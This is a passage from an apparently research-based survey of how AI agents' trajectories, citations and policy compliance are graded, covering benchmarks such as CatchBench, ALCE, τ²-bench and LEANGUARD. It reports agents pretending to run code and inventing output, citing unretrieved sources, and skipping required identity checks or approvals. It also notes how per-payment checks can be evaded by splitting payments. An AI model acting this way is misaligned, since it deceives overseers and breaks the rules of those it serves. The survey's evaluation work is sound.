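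*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on 126 shorter runs, all of which had failed, so each contained an error. The best method tested named the right step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. With so few runs, the margin of error on the best score is about nine percentage points either way.

Exact-match scores like these may make graders look worse than they are. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found that models came within one step of the right answer much more often than they identified it exactly. Some models may have named the tool reply that revealed the error instead of the decision that caused it, which would still help someone reading the run.

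When first errors cluster at one step, a grader can score well at locating them without reading the runs. In the flawed runs of *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of agents' work on scientific tasks, 68.1% of first errors came at the first step, so a grader that always named that step would score 68.1%. Many first errors in the HotpotQA and GAIA runs also come at the first step, often because of an invalid tool call. Any first-error score therefore needs to be compared with the score from always guessing the same step.

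Judging whether a whole run succeeded seems much easier than finding its first error. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an automatic judge that agrees with people about whole runs as often as people agree with one another.

### Choosing between two actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets graders a simpler task. The grader is given the run so far and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong, and has to pick the correct one, so random guessing is right half the time.

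The benchmark has 984 such pairs. Some of the wrong actions come from models that departed from a correct run at a single step. Others come from complete failed runs, in which a model located the first error and proposed a correction. Three models voted on whether each pair was valid, and people checked some of the disputed ones. Human judgments agreed with the models' verdicts on 96% of a random sample of 100 pairs.

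These are the percentages of correct choices, by source of the tasks:

| Grader | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Small grader trained on tool use | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, trained on mathematics | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |

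Skill at checking mathematics helped very little here. The grader trained on tool use had the best average, but only because of its score on BFCL. GPT-5 beat it on the other three sources. The grader's training data also included other examples from BFCL and ToolSandbox.

Surprisingly, strong general models did worse than guessing on BFCL, even though GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had helped to vote on the pairs. In one example that suggests a reason, a user asks an agent to copy some files into another directory. The simulated system's copy command works only within the current directory, so the agent has to change directory first. The action marked wrong would have worked on an ordinary computer. A company's payment system may have similar quirks, and a grader that has never seen them could reject correct steps and approve faulty ones.

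When Li and colleagues used graders to choose among an agent's eight attempts, graders that scored below 50% on the benchmark often made the agent perform worse than it did without a grader.

### Agents that operate ordinary software

Graders of computer-use agents also have to read screenshots. *CUARewardBench* contains 272 runs in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor, but it labels only 346 key steps. Steps labeled good advance the task in a way that isn't obvious, while those labeled bad look reasonable but set it back. The benchmark largely leaves out redundant steps because annotators found them hard to identify reliably, so it avoids most of the neutral cases that cause trouble in *AgentProcessBench*.

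The best single model in the original test judged 67.9% of the key steps correctly. Shang and colleagues report 77.7% for GPT-5 and 81.2% for their own system, which judges each action together with the other actions that serve the same subgoal. Calling every step good would score 52.6%.

A grader can also be more reliable if it is allowed to abstain. *CUARewardBench* required three combinations of model and prompt to agree before giving a verdict. They agreed on only about 45% of the steps, but about 83% of those verdicts were correct. A company could have a person grade the remaining 55% or so.

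Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, published a benchmark that labels every step a computer-use agent takes. CUAStepBench has 5,634 labelled steps from 278 tasks in 177 applications. Only about 500 of the steps are errors, so a grader that approved everything would be right about 91% of the time and find nothing. Wan and colleagues instead report F1, which here combines the share of flagged steps that are really wrong with the share of wrong steps that the grader flags:

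| System | Flagged steps that are wrong | Wrong steps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, with large models | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7 |
| Shang and colleagues' system | 30.9% | 57.0% | 40.1 |

The first system misses more than half of the errors. The second finds more, but fewer than a third of its warnings are correct.

These scores probably understate performance on typical runs, because Wan and colleagues kept the tasks whose outcome their system was unsure about. An independent expert who judged the same runs without seeing the labels reached an F1 of 82.2 on whether each whole run succeeded, compared with 77.9 for the best automatic judge. There is no comparable human score for single steps, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from steps that people would also find hard.

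Long runs may be hard to grade partly because they contain so many images. Wan and colleagues gave a small model the one screenshot that settled whether a run had succeeded, then added others from the same run. The model's F1 fell from 68 to 61, even though the decisive screenshot was always included. Adding images of meaningless noise didn't lower the score, so the drop seems to have come from the related but irrelevant content in the extra screenshots.

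### Professional work is mostly missing

None of these benchmarks tests graders on anything close to a banker's or lawyer's full day of work. Runs in *AgentProcessBench* average 8.5 steps, and *CUARewardBench* excludes runs of 25 steps or more. Traverse has runs of up to 200 steps, but they concern software, terminal commands and biological data. The assignments in *DeepFinance* would take a person several days. If graders already struggle to find the first error among 30 steps, good results on short runs are weak evidence that they can grade assignments of that size.

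The customer-service tasks in *AgentProcessBench* are the most like case decisions, because the agent has to apply a written policy to a particular customer. The agent tends to make its first error late in these runs, often by breaking the policy or misreading a new request. A grader that checked only the opening steps would therefore miss many of these errors.

The annotators of *AgentProcessBench* had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. They were well qualified to recognise an invalid tool call or a misread reply. But an agent can make valid tool calls, read every reply correctly and still choose a discount rate that bankers would reject for that kind of company. Two computer scientists could easily agree that such a step was fine, and their agreement would count towards the 89.1%.

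## How is the use of evidence scored?

A grader with no training in banking can't judge whether a discount rate is sensible, but it can open the source cited for the rate and see whether the number is there. This makes citations one of the easier parts of professional work to check automatically. Most automatic checks measure citation support, meaning whether the cited source says what the sentence citing it claims. But support is only one of five things a reader may want to know about the evidence, as the invoice memo from the first section illustrates:

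| Question | What a grader needs to answer it | Answer for the invoice memo |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A way to look it up | Yes, all three documents do |
| Does it support the claim? | The claim and the source's text | Not for the euro figure: the rate table gives 1.10, but €48,696 requires 1.15 |
| Is it authoritative? | Knowledge of the field | Yes, if it is the company's official rate table |
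| Did the agent open it? | The trajectory | Yes, at step 3 |
| Did the agent leave out important evidence? | Knowledge of what else there was to find | No, these documents settle the matter |

A grader that checked only whether the sources exist and whether the agent opened them would find nothing wrong with the memo. Checking whether the cited source supports the figure catches the mistake, but would miss it if the memo had cited a currency blog that gave the same wrong rate of 1.15.

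### From a report to a list of verdicts

To check support, a grader first splits the report into claims. Suppose the memo contains the sentence "The invoice comes to €48,696, below the policy's threshold of €50,000." It makes two claims, an amount to check against the invoice and the rate table, and a threshold to check against the policy. A checker that compared the whole sentence with the policy alone would reject it, even though the policy contains the threshold. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) reports that complicated sentences make automatic checks less accurate but cause little trouble for experienced reviewers, who can tell what each citation is meant to support.

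The grader then matches each claim to its citations, retrieves the text of the cited sources, and decides whether the text supports the claim. Early systems used a small model trained to recognise when one text implies another. Newer ones usually use a model judge.

The judge also has to assess whether a citation supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has its judge give one verdict on whether the original citation supports a claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. A true claim that cites the wrong document fails the first test but passes the second.

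### Citation recall and precision

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), Gao, Yen and colleagues turned these verdicts into two scores that researchers still use. Their benchmark is called ALCE.

citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations / all claims

citation precision = citations that contribute support / all citations

For recall, the checker reads all the sources cited for a claim together. For precision, a citation counts only if the claim is fully supported and the citation isn't irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it can't support the claim alone and the other citations still support the claim without it. Here is how an invented report with ten claims would score:

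| Claim | Citations | What the sources show | Claims supported | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One each | Each source supports its claim | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Two | The sources support the claim only together | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | Two | One supports the claim, the other is off topic | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | One | The source supports half of the claim | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | One | The source contradicts the claim | 0 | 0 |
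| 10 | None | | 0 | |
| Total | 11 | | 7 of 10 | 8 of 11 |

Recall is 70% and precision is 73%. The agent could raise precision to 8/9, or 89%, by deleting the citations for claims 8 and 9, but the report would be no better supported and recall would stay at 70%. The two scores are therefore best read together.

Even together, the two scores don't measure whether a report is good. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get nearly perfect scores on both by copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing it. These answers left out much of what the question asked for, and a separate measure of correctness detected the omissions.

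ALCE's automatic verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. One weakness is that the method cannot detect partial support, as in claim 8, though some later measures give credit for it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studies a benchmark that counts partly supporting citations towards precision. This would raise the invented report's precision to 9 of 11 citations, or 82%.

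### Checking citations in long reports

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, automated the whole procedure for agents that search the web and write long reports. Their benchmark has 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts each statement together with the web address it cites, and merges statements that take the same fact from the same page. Another program downloads the page, and Gemini decides whether it supports the statement. This gives two measures:

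citation accuracy = supported pairs of statement and page / all pairs, averaged over the tasks

effective citations = average number of supported pairs per task

Citation accuracy resembles precision, because a claim without a citation doesn't affect it. But the checker looks at each page separately, so both citations for claim 6 would fail unless the extraction step split the claim in the right place. If both fail, the invented report has 6 supported pairs out of 11, or 55%. The same report can therefore score 55%, 73% or 82%, even if every checker reads the sources perfectly.

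To validate the check, Du and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 random pairs. Gemini's verdicts matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. Errors of this size hardly affect an average. If 80 of 100 citations were good, Gemini would accept about 77 of them and about two of the bad ones, so the measured accuracy would be about 78%.

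The sample is small, though. If unsupported citations were as rare in it as in most of the reports, the 92% may be based on only about 20 pairs. Du and colleagues ran a much larger study with more than 70 annotators, but it tested their measure of overall report quality, so it doesn't add to the evidence on citations.

The scores also depend on the task. When *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) applied the same measures to revised prompts with stricter demands for evidence, citation accuracy fell for most systems.

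### More citations or more accurate ones?

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, describe a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy. They write that Gemini's research agent produces 111 citations with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's produces only 31 with 90% accuracy. These figures match the ones Du and colleagues had published earlier that year, in which 111 and 31 are the numbers of supported citations. The totals must therefore be higher. Dividing by the accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many unsupported citations each report contained:

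| Research agent, spring 2025 | Supported citations per report | Citation accuracy | Unsupported citations per report (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 111.2 | 81.4% | 25 |
| OpenAI | 40.8 | 78.0% | 12 |
| Perplexity | 31.3 | 90.2% | 3 |
| Grok | 8.2 | 83.6% | 2 |

Gemini's reports had more than three times as many supported citations as Perplexity's, but also about seven times as many unsupported ones. Someone looking for leads might prefer Gemini's report, while someone who has to sign it might prefer Perplexity's.

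The other agents don't fit the trade-off well. OpenAI's agent had far fewer supported citations than Gemini's and was also less accurate. Grok's had the fewest but was less accurate than Perplexity's. Comparing four products that differ in many ways can't show that adding citations makes an agent less accurate. Testing that would require varying the number of citations while keeping the agent the same.

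### Invented sources and unread ones

A support check that starts from the finished report can't show whether the agent read its sources. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) also uses the agent's trajectory. The benchmark, published in November, tests agents on 65 clinical questions and compares their answers with recent Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarise medical research. The agents search two databases of medical articles before answering.

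An agent earns three points for getting the direction of a treatment's effect right and two for correctly estimating its size. It loses six points for citing a source that it invented or never retrieved. The positive points add up to between 10 and 12, so an otherwise perfect answer worth 11 points would score (11 − 6) / 11 = 0.45 with one such citation. Gumus treats any score below 0.6 as a failure.

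A program applies this penalty by comparing the article identifiers in the answer with those the search tools returned. In a pilot, a model judge imposed the penalty wrongly in some cases and missed others that deserved it. The program is more reliable, but it counts an article as retrieved even if it only appeared in a list of search results. An agent can therefore cite an article without penalty after seeing little more than its title. In the main test, only 8 of 780 runs cited something the agent hadn't retrieved.

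Relevance was much harder to judge. An answer loses four points if it cites a retrieved but irrelevant source, and one model judge applied this penalty to 1% of answers while another applied it to 43% of the same answers. The difference was large enough to change the agents' ranking. The judges may have disagreed about indirectly relevant sources, which the rubric doesn't clearly allow or forbid.

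The rubrics are still Gumus's drafts. Physicians are reviewing them but haven't graded any answers, so nobody knows whether clinicians would agree with the scores, or whether they would consider an invented citation worse than a wrong estimate.

### Evidence the agent missed

EvidenceAgentBench also reports that 29.8% of answers failed when the agent had never retrieved the relevant Cochrane review, compared with 2.3% when it had read the review. Harder questions might explain some of this gap, but among answers to the same question, those from agents that had read the review also tended to score higher. Checking an answer's citations would not reveal that the review was missing, because the check covers only what the agent chose to cite.

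To score omissions, a grader needs a list of what the agent should have found. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) built 750 cases with such lists for *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* The agents moderate online forums, handle shop orders and review Wikipedia edits. The first page they see often suggests the wrong decision, and the evidence for the right one is on another page. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the customer's order history.

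One score is the share of required pages that the agent visited. The page where a case starts can count as one of them, so an agent can get credit without investigating. In the Wikipedia cases, most models scored about 30%, mostly from credit for the starting page.

To score reasoning, a model judge compares the agent's written explanation with the list of required facts and the correct decision. An explanation that identifies the issue, cites the specific evidence and reasons soundly gets 1. One that points in the right direction but lacks key details gets between 0.4 and 0.6. Sakib and colleagues had two annotators mark 100 cases and found a correlation of 0.92 between the judge's scores and the annotators'. That is impressive, but the correlation would be just as high if the judge were consistently too strict. The kappa of 0.87 they also report measures how well the two annotators agreed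 with each other on the 20 cases both of them marked.

Agents scored higher on decisions than on reasoning in 22 of 24 combinations of model and type of work. In forum moderation, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% on decisions and 28.0% on reasoning. Sakib and colleagues conclude that agents often reach correct decisions without the evidence that should justify them. This is plausible, since an agent choosing among a few actions will sometimes be right by luck. But part of the gap may come from the scoring. Decisions close to the correct one earn 0.8 points, and an agent may lose reasoning points if it relied on good evidence that isn't on the list of facts or wrote only a short explanation.

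A separate program searches the explanations for numbers, names and web addresses that aren't on the list or any page the agent visited. It found invented details in 12.6% of runs. Such a check can also flag correct work. The correct euro amount for the invoice, €50,909, appears in none of the three documents because the agent has to calculate it.

### How often support checks and experts disagree

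In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence from law. In their system, one model drafts a legal answer and a second checks each claim against its source, labelling it supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Two people with legal training labelled 148 of these claims without seeing the second model's labels. They agreed on 131 claims (88.5%), and the model chose the same label as they did for only 45.8% of those.

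It did better at the simpler task of separating supported claims from all others. The precision and recall that Qian and colleagues report imply these counts:

| | Experts find a problem | Experts find the claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the claim | 77 | 19 |
| Model passes the claim | 11 | 24 |

The model caught 77 of the 88 problems, or 87.5%. That probably overstates how many it would catch in ordinary use. Qian and colleagues chose equal numbers of claims for each of the model's four labels, so the model had flagged about three quarters of the sample. Among the 35 claims it passed, the experts found a problem with 11, or nearly a third. If the same rates held for a memo in which the model passed 80 claims and flagged 20, it would catch about 16 problems and miss about 25. A lawyer could use the flags to decide what to check first, but shouldn't assume the remaining claims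 are sound.

In medicine, the judge that did well on hospital summaries had a narrower task than checking a report based on many published studies. EvidenceAgentBench has no comparison with physicians yet for that broader task.

Research on scientific reports shows how much depends on the choice of checker. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on identical answers from research agents. Depending on the checker, between about 3% and 18% of the citations were unsupported. They also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. Three of the five performed as follows:

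| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% |

GPT-4o rejected more than half of the claims that people considered supported. These pairs were probably harder than most citations in the agents' answers, but they show that a high rate of unsupported citations may come from a strict checker rather than a careless agent. The checkers also tended to flag different citations. Goo and colleagues compared three of them and found agreement of between 0.27 and 0.30 on what to flag. At 0.3, two checkers that each flagged ten citations would have three in common.

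Their solution is to choose what share of unsupported citations a checker should catch, then set its threshold using examples that people have labelled. Suppose the target is 90% and people have labelled 99 citations as unsupported. The developer sorts the 99 by the checker's score, from lowest to highest, takes the 90th score as the threshold, and flags every new citation that scores at or below it. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, provided it comes from the same kind of material as the 99. A weak checker may also flag many good citations, which people then have to review.

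### Where the disagreements come from

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared support labels from GPT-4o and human judges for answers from 45 submissions to a search competition. When people labeled from scratch, their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time, and most disagreements involved partial support. Another person who reviewed disputed cases agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judge. The paper notes that people sometimes make mistakes because they don't read the passages carefully.

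Hwang and colleagues found a more consistent pattern in computer-science reports, where the model judge was more lenient than the expert in 85% of disagreements about citations. Users also disagree about the boundary between partly and fully supported claims. When 11 people tried *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool that checks references in scientific manuscripts, one of them would have marked about a third of the partly supported claims as fully supported.

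A claim can also match its source on the facts but state them too confidently. In EvidenceAgentBench, the most common fault was wording that didn't fit the certainty of the evidence, and in 78% of those answers the wording was too strong. One example is saying that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence is weak and the rubric requires "may". A checker that compares only the direction and size of the effect would accept that sentence. Gumus has left the physicians to decide whether this example should lose a point.

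Claims about what a document doesn't contain are also difficult to check, because no single passage can support them. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, an answer states that a contract doesn't address who owns intellectual property, and cites a clause about sharing revenue. The model marked the claim unsupported because the clause is about something else, but a checker would have to read the whole contract to find out whether the claim is true.

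Numbers in PDF tables can be hard to verify because converting the PDF to plain text may separate them from their row or column headings. *CompareDR* therefore tells its judge not to rely on an unverified PDF table alone for exact arithmetic. It also has a separate label for insufficient material, so that a source the checker couldn't obtain, such as an article behind a paywall, doesn't count as contradicting the claim.

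The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues studied gives a citation half credit when only the source's title is available, for example because of copyright. This avoids failing every such citation, but a title can show that a source is on topic and rarely that it contains a particular number. Web pages can also change between the agent's visit and the check, so the checker may reject a citation that was correct when the agent wrote it. If the trajectory stores the text of every page the agent opened, the checker can use that text instead.

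## How is compliance with rules and procedures scored?

The agent in the invoice case cited its company's policy and then broke it. A citation check can't catch this because it covers only what the agent writes, while the policy also governs what the agent does. An agent can also reach a correct result through a forbidden shortcut, as agents in the patient-advocacy cases did when they acted without required permission.

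Gritta and colleagues saw several such shortcuts when they ran research agents on 20 multi-step questions. Agents took an answer from a picture's caption instead of analysing the picture, or read only the abstract of a paper. Some pretended to run code and made up the output. These shortcuts often give right answers, because captions are usually accurate and models remember many facts. But the answer may be wrong the next time, and the run contains no evidence that a reviewer could use to check whether it is right.

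Gritta and colleagues wrote a checklist about the procedure for each question, with 133 yes-or-no items across all the checklists. A model judge answered the items from the full trajectory. One question asked how many points the drivers over 28 had scored in a Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 got the right total but added up the points itself, although the procedure required code. It met 11 of the 12 items but scored 84 out of 100 because the item it missed had a high weight. GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 for following the procedure but got the total wrong.

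On the runs of a third model, o3-mini, the judge's answers matched people's at least 94% of the time. Those runs met only about half of the items, so the judge can't have been answering yes to everything. The study is small, but it suggests that judges can handle precise, factual questions about a run. A program could answer some of these questions without a judge. For example, it could detect that an agent only pretended to run code, because the trajectory would contain no call to the code tool.

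Whether an agent should lose many points for skipping a calculator is a separate question. Sharma and colleagues found that airline agents also skipped it, in one case correctly writing "$248 + $259 = $507". They point out that instructions to agents often don't separate commands from advice. Whoever is responsible for the procedure has to decide which rules are mandatory before anyone can score compliance fairly.

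### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example for invoices | What a program looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Required action | Look up the official exchange rate | At least one call that opens the rate table |
| Forbidden action | Never change a supplier's bank details | Any call that changes them |
| Required order | Get a second approval before a large payment | An earlier approval for each large payment |
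| Rule that needs interpretation | Make reasonable enquiries about unusual invoices | No fixed pattern |

The first three become searches through the record of the agent's actions. Searching for forbidden actions is difficult because the program has to account for everything each tool can do. For example, an agent with a general command line could change bank details without using the tool meant for that. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks each action before it takes effect. It blocks calls to any tool whose effects it can't determine, and these made up 13% of the calls it stopped in a test with simulated attacks.

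A person or a model has to judge compliance with rules that need interpretation, and people often disagree about it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators judged whether agents had followed a written customer-service policy in 120 conversations. After a first round, they met to agree on a criterion and then judged the conversations again. In the second round they agreed on 74% of the conversations, with a kappa of only 0.306. The written policy wasn't enough to make these two annotators agree reliably, though two are too few to show how much experts in general would disagree.

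### The approval rule, run twice

To write the invoice policy's approval rule formally, let *p* stand for any scheduled payment and *a* for any second approval in the record:

for every *p*: if euros(*p*) > 50,000, there is an *a* with invoice(*a*) = invoice(*p*) and time(*a*) < time(*p*)

The approval must be for the invoice being paid, so an approval for one supplier cannot cover a payment to another. It must also come before the payment, so an approval added afterwards does not count. For rules of this kind, LEANGUARD has an operator called ONCE, which is true if a matching event happened earlier.

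A program can get the euro amount from the agent's memo or calculate it from the invoice and the rate table:

| | Agent's own figure | Recomputed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €48,696 | $56,000 / 1.10 = €50,909 |
| Above €50,000? | No | Yes |
| Earlier second approval? | Not needed | None on record |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Both columns apply the same rule to the same run, but with the agent's figure, the program repeats the agent's mistake and approves the payment. A correct rule can give a wrong result if its facts are wrong, so the facts should come from a source that the agent can't alter. LEANGUARD takes them from the underlying database and ignores claims made by the agent or found in a tool's output about, say, a customer's consent. Sankar and colleagues prove mathematically that their program never allows an action that the coded rules forbid, but the proof assumes that the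 facts are true.

Compliance checks can also go wrong when the model doing the checking has incomplete facts. In Im's experiment, a model checked actions before they took effect, and it rejected a legitimate change to a shop order five times. The main reason given was that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. The shop's system had confirmed it, but the model received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status began at character 950.

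If the exchange rate is missing, a badly written program might treat the amount as zero and pass the payment. LEANGUARD refuses an action whenever a fact it needs is missing. A program that grades finished runs could instead mark the result as undetermined, as *CompareDR*'s judge does when it lacks the material to check a citation.

A pass may also mean that the rule never applied. The approval requirement, for example, doesn't apply to the $54,000 invoice, so catching the wrong exchange rate there would take a second rule requiring the rate used to match the rate table. *Maat* (2026) lists several reasons why a check may raise no alarm: the test never creates the fault, an earlier check stops the run first, or the rule reads the wrong field.

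The approval rule also applies to each payment separately, so an agent could split a €60,000 bill into two payments of €30,000 and both would pass. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy, including violations that only show up in a running total. Adding up all payments for the same purchase before comparing them with the limit would catch split payments, provided the records show which payments belong together.

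### What τ²-bench checks

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service benchmark, gives an agent a written policy, a set of tools and a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. Much of its scoring comes from an earlier version, *τ-bench* (2024), in which the policy permits only one outcome for each task. The agent succeeds if the final database matches that outcome and the customer has received all the necessary information. For example, if the policy forbids a cancellation, the booking must still be in the database at the end.

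Checking the final state of the database catches violations that leave it wrong, but it can miss an agent that skips an identity check and then makes the right change. τ²-bench can also check whether particular actions took place, but success in the phone-company tasks depends only on the final state. Sharma and colleagues found seven cases in which o4-mini changed an account without the required identity check. Im cites a study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

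Im's human labels point to the same weakness. τ²-bench's score matched them 82% of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but only 65% of the time on whether it had followed the policy. Calling every run compliant would have matched the policy labels 69% of the time. The annotators often disagreed about compliance, so those labels are uncertain, but they don't support reading a τ²-bench score as a measure of compliance.

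Most companies have no reference database, so they would probably use a model judge. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent changed data when it should not have. As a judge, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, even with the policy in its prompt. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect.

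Im also tried a simple rule, which compares whether the task called for a change with whether a change happened. It caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55. The 11 were easy for this rule to catch, because a conversation counted among them only if the agent had made a change the task didn't call for. Im's broader count is more informative. People judged the decision to change data, or not to, as wrong in 53 conversations. The simple rule caught 24 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, though the model also failed 11 of the 55 good conversations. The rule's misses were mostly changes that were called for but had the wrong content or timing.

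### Counting only compliant work

One way to combine success and compliance is to give no credit for a task unless the agent also followed every rule. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call this completion under policy:

completion under policy = tasks completed without any violation / all tasks

One measure counts a task as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. Good work can't make up for a violation, as it could in a weighted sum, and an agent that avoids violations by doing nothing gets no credit. The benchmark that uses this measure has 375 tasks in three business web applications and 3,057 rules, such as asking the user before deleting a record. Three agents completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without a violation, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

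Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Some of that drop is expected, since more rules mean more chances to break one, and tasks with more rules may also be harder. The agents tested are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports much newer results, from November and early December 2026. It tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as checking bills and planning trips. Ninety of the tasks have rubrics, which together contain 340 criteria for correctness and 381 for safety. An attempt passes only if it meets all the criteria for its task. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts.

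Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion. That figure depends on a model judge that may be too strict about safety. When people reviewed a sample of its verdicts, they confirmed 81 of 84 safety passes but only 10 of 17 fails. The true rate could well be lower than 11.2%, although 17 fails is a small sample.

The label "safety" also covers different kinds of faults. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a safety criterion because their plan didn't account for picking up a child from school. Many of the plans may simply have left out the pickup, and Koc and colleagues warn against reading the number as a count of children left without care.

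Requiring work to meet every criterion can also hide how good it was. In a task about choosing a restaurant for a group, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right one, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the files they had relied on. An auditor might want those files named, but a group of friends would be satisfied with the right restaurant. Koc and colleagues also report correctness and safety separately.

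### Right decisions with incomplete reasons

For case decisions, compliance also means deciding for the right reasons. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two responses that an outcome grader would score the same, because both correctly reject a claim. The first rejects it for missing a deadline, although a valid waiver had removed that deadline. The second recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because it isn't covered.

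The benchmark has 452 cases about policies, contracts, government regulations and basketball transactions. Each comes with a reference that lists the conditions to assess, the rules and evidence that bear on them, and how they combine into a decision. A response has a complete justification if it passes five checks, shown here with invented failures from the invoice case:

| Check | What it requires | Example of a failure |
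|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Each judgment relies on the right rule | Applying the travel-expense policy |
| Condition | Every required condition is judged correctly | Finding that the amount is below €50,000 |
| Evidence | The facts support each judgment | Using a rate that isn't in the rate table |
| Aggregation | The judgments combine into the decision as the rules prescribe | Finding the amount above the limit but requiring no approval |
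| Outcome | The final decision is correct | Clearing the payment |

Exceptions count as conditions, so the first response about the claim would fail for overlooking the waiver.

GPT-5.6 Sol first extracts the rules, judgments and evidence from the response's written reasoning, without seeing the reference. Ordinary code then compares the extracted statements with the reference. Zhao and colleagues graded about 86,000 responses from six models this way. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete justifications, with rates from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst. Telling the models to state every condition, rule and piece of evidence lowered the average by only one or two percentage points.

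An incomplete justification can still be sound. If one unmet condition is enough to reject an application, a response that names only that condition is logical, but the check would mark it incomplete for leaving out the others. Assuming the labels are accurate, the 40.2% is therefore an upper limit on how often the models reached a right answer through bad reasoning.

To test the labels, three senior legal professionals reviewed 720 responses. Their majority verdict matched the automatic one 87.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.739. Agreement was 97.8% for contracts and 79.4% for basketball transactions. The reviewers also had the reference, so the result mainly shows that the method applies it much as experts would.

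Model judges did far worse without the reference. Zhao and colleagues gave 15 of them a rubric describing what a complete justification needs, and also tested three existing scoring models. They measured how often each scored a complete justification higher than an incomplete one when both answers were correct. Guessing would give 50%. The best judge reached 57.3%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 56.0%. Llama 3.1 70B, another judge, accepted 98% of the complete justifications but rejected only 10% of the incomplete ones.

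Only the code had the answer key, and it relied on a model to read the responses, so this doesn't show that code is better than a model judge at the same task. A company's own grader would also lack a key, since new cases come without one. Training helped somewhat in that situation. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on the benchmark's labels, and it reached 69.2% on new cases without seeing the reference. At its chosen threshold, it still missed about two thirds of the incomplete justifications.

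The cases also supply the rules and facts in advance. An agent that has to search for them could miss an exception before it starts reasoning.

### From written policy to code

Someone has to translate a policy into checks before a program can apply it. For LEANGUARD, a language model drafted code from τ²-bench's three policies, and people reviewed and corrected it. The resulting 45 rules, written in 583 lines, cover only the parts of the policies that a program can enforce by checking tool calls, and two of them are stricter than the original text. LEANGUARD stopped 164 calls solely because of these two rules, and a grader using the same code would wrongly count all 164 as violations of the written policy.

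With LEANGUARD running, agents carried out no action that the coded rules forbid. A model judge that read the full written policy still found violations in 5.6% of the conversations, compared with 9.7% without LEANGUARD. Some of the remaining violations are probably breaches of rules that nobody had coded, and others may be the judge's mistakes. Sankar and colleagues' proof can't be used to tell them apart, because it covers how the program applies the coded rules, not whether those rules match the policy.

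Sharma and colleagues automated more of the translation by using a model to extract rules from an agent's instructions. People checked ten of these rules against the original text and found that nine were accurate and one was missing a condition. Losing a condition can be a serious mistake. Without "above €50,000", for example, the invoice rule would require a second approval for every payment. The model also sometimes extracted the same rule twice in different forms, so an agent could lose points twice for one violation.

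Test cases can expose such errors here too. For the invoice rule, they would include an approval that arrives a minute after the payment and an approval for a different invoice. An accountant can say what should happen in each of these cases more easily than they can review the code.

### Exceptions and conflicts

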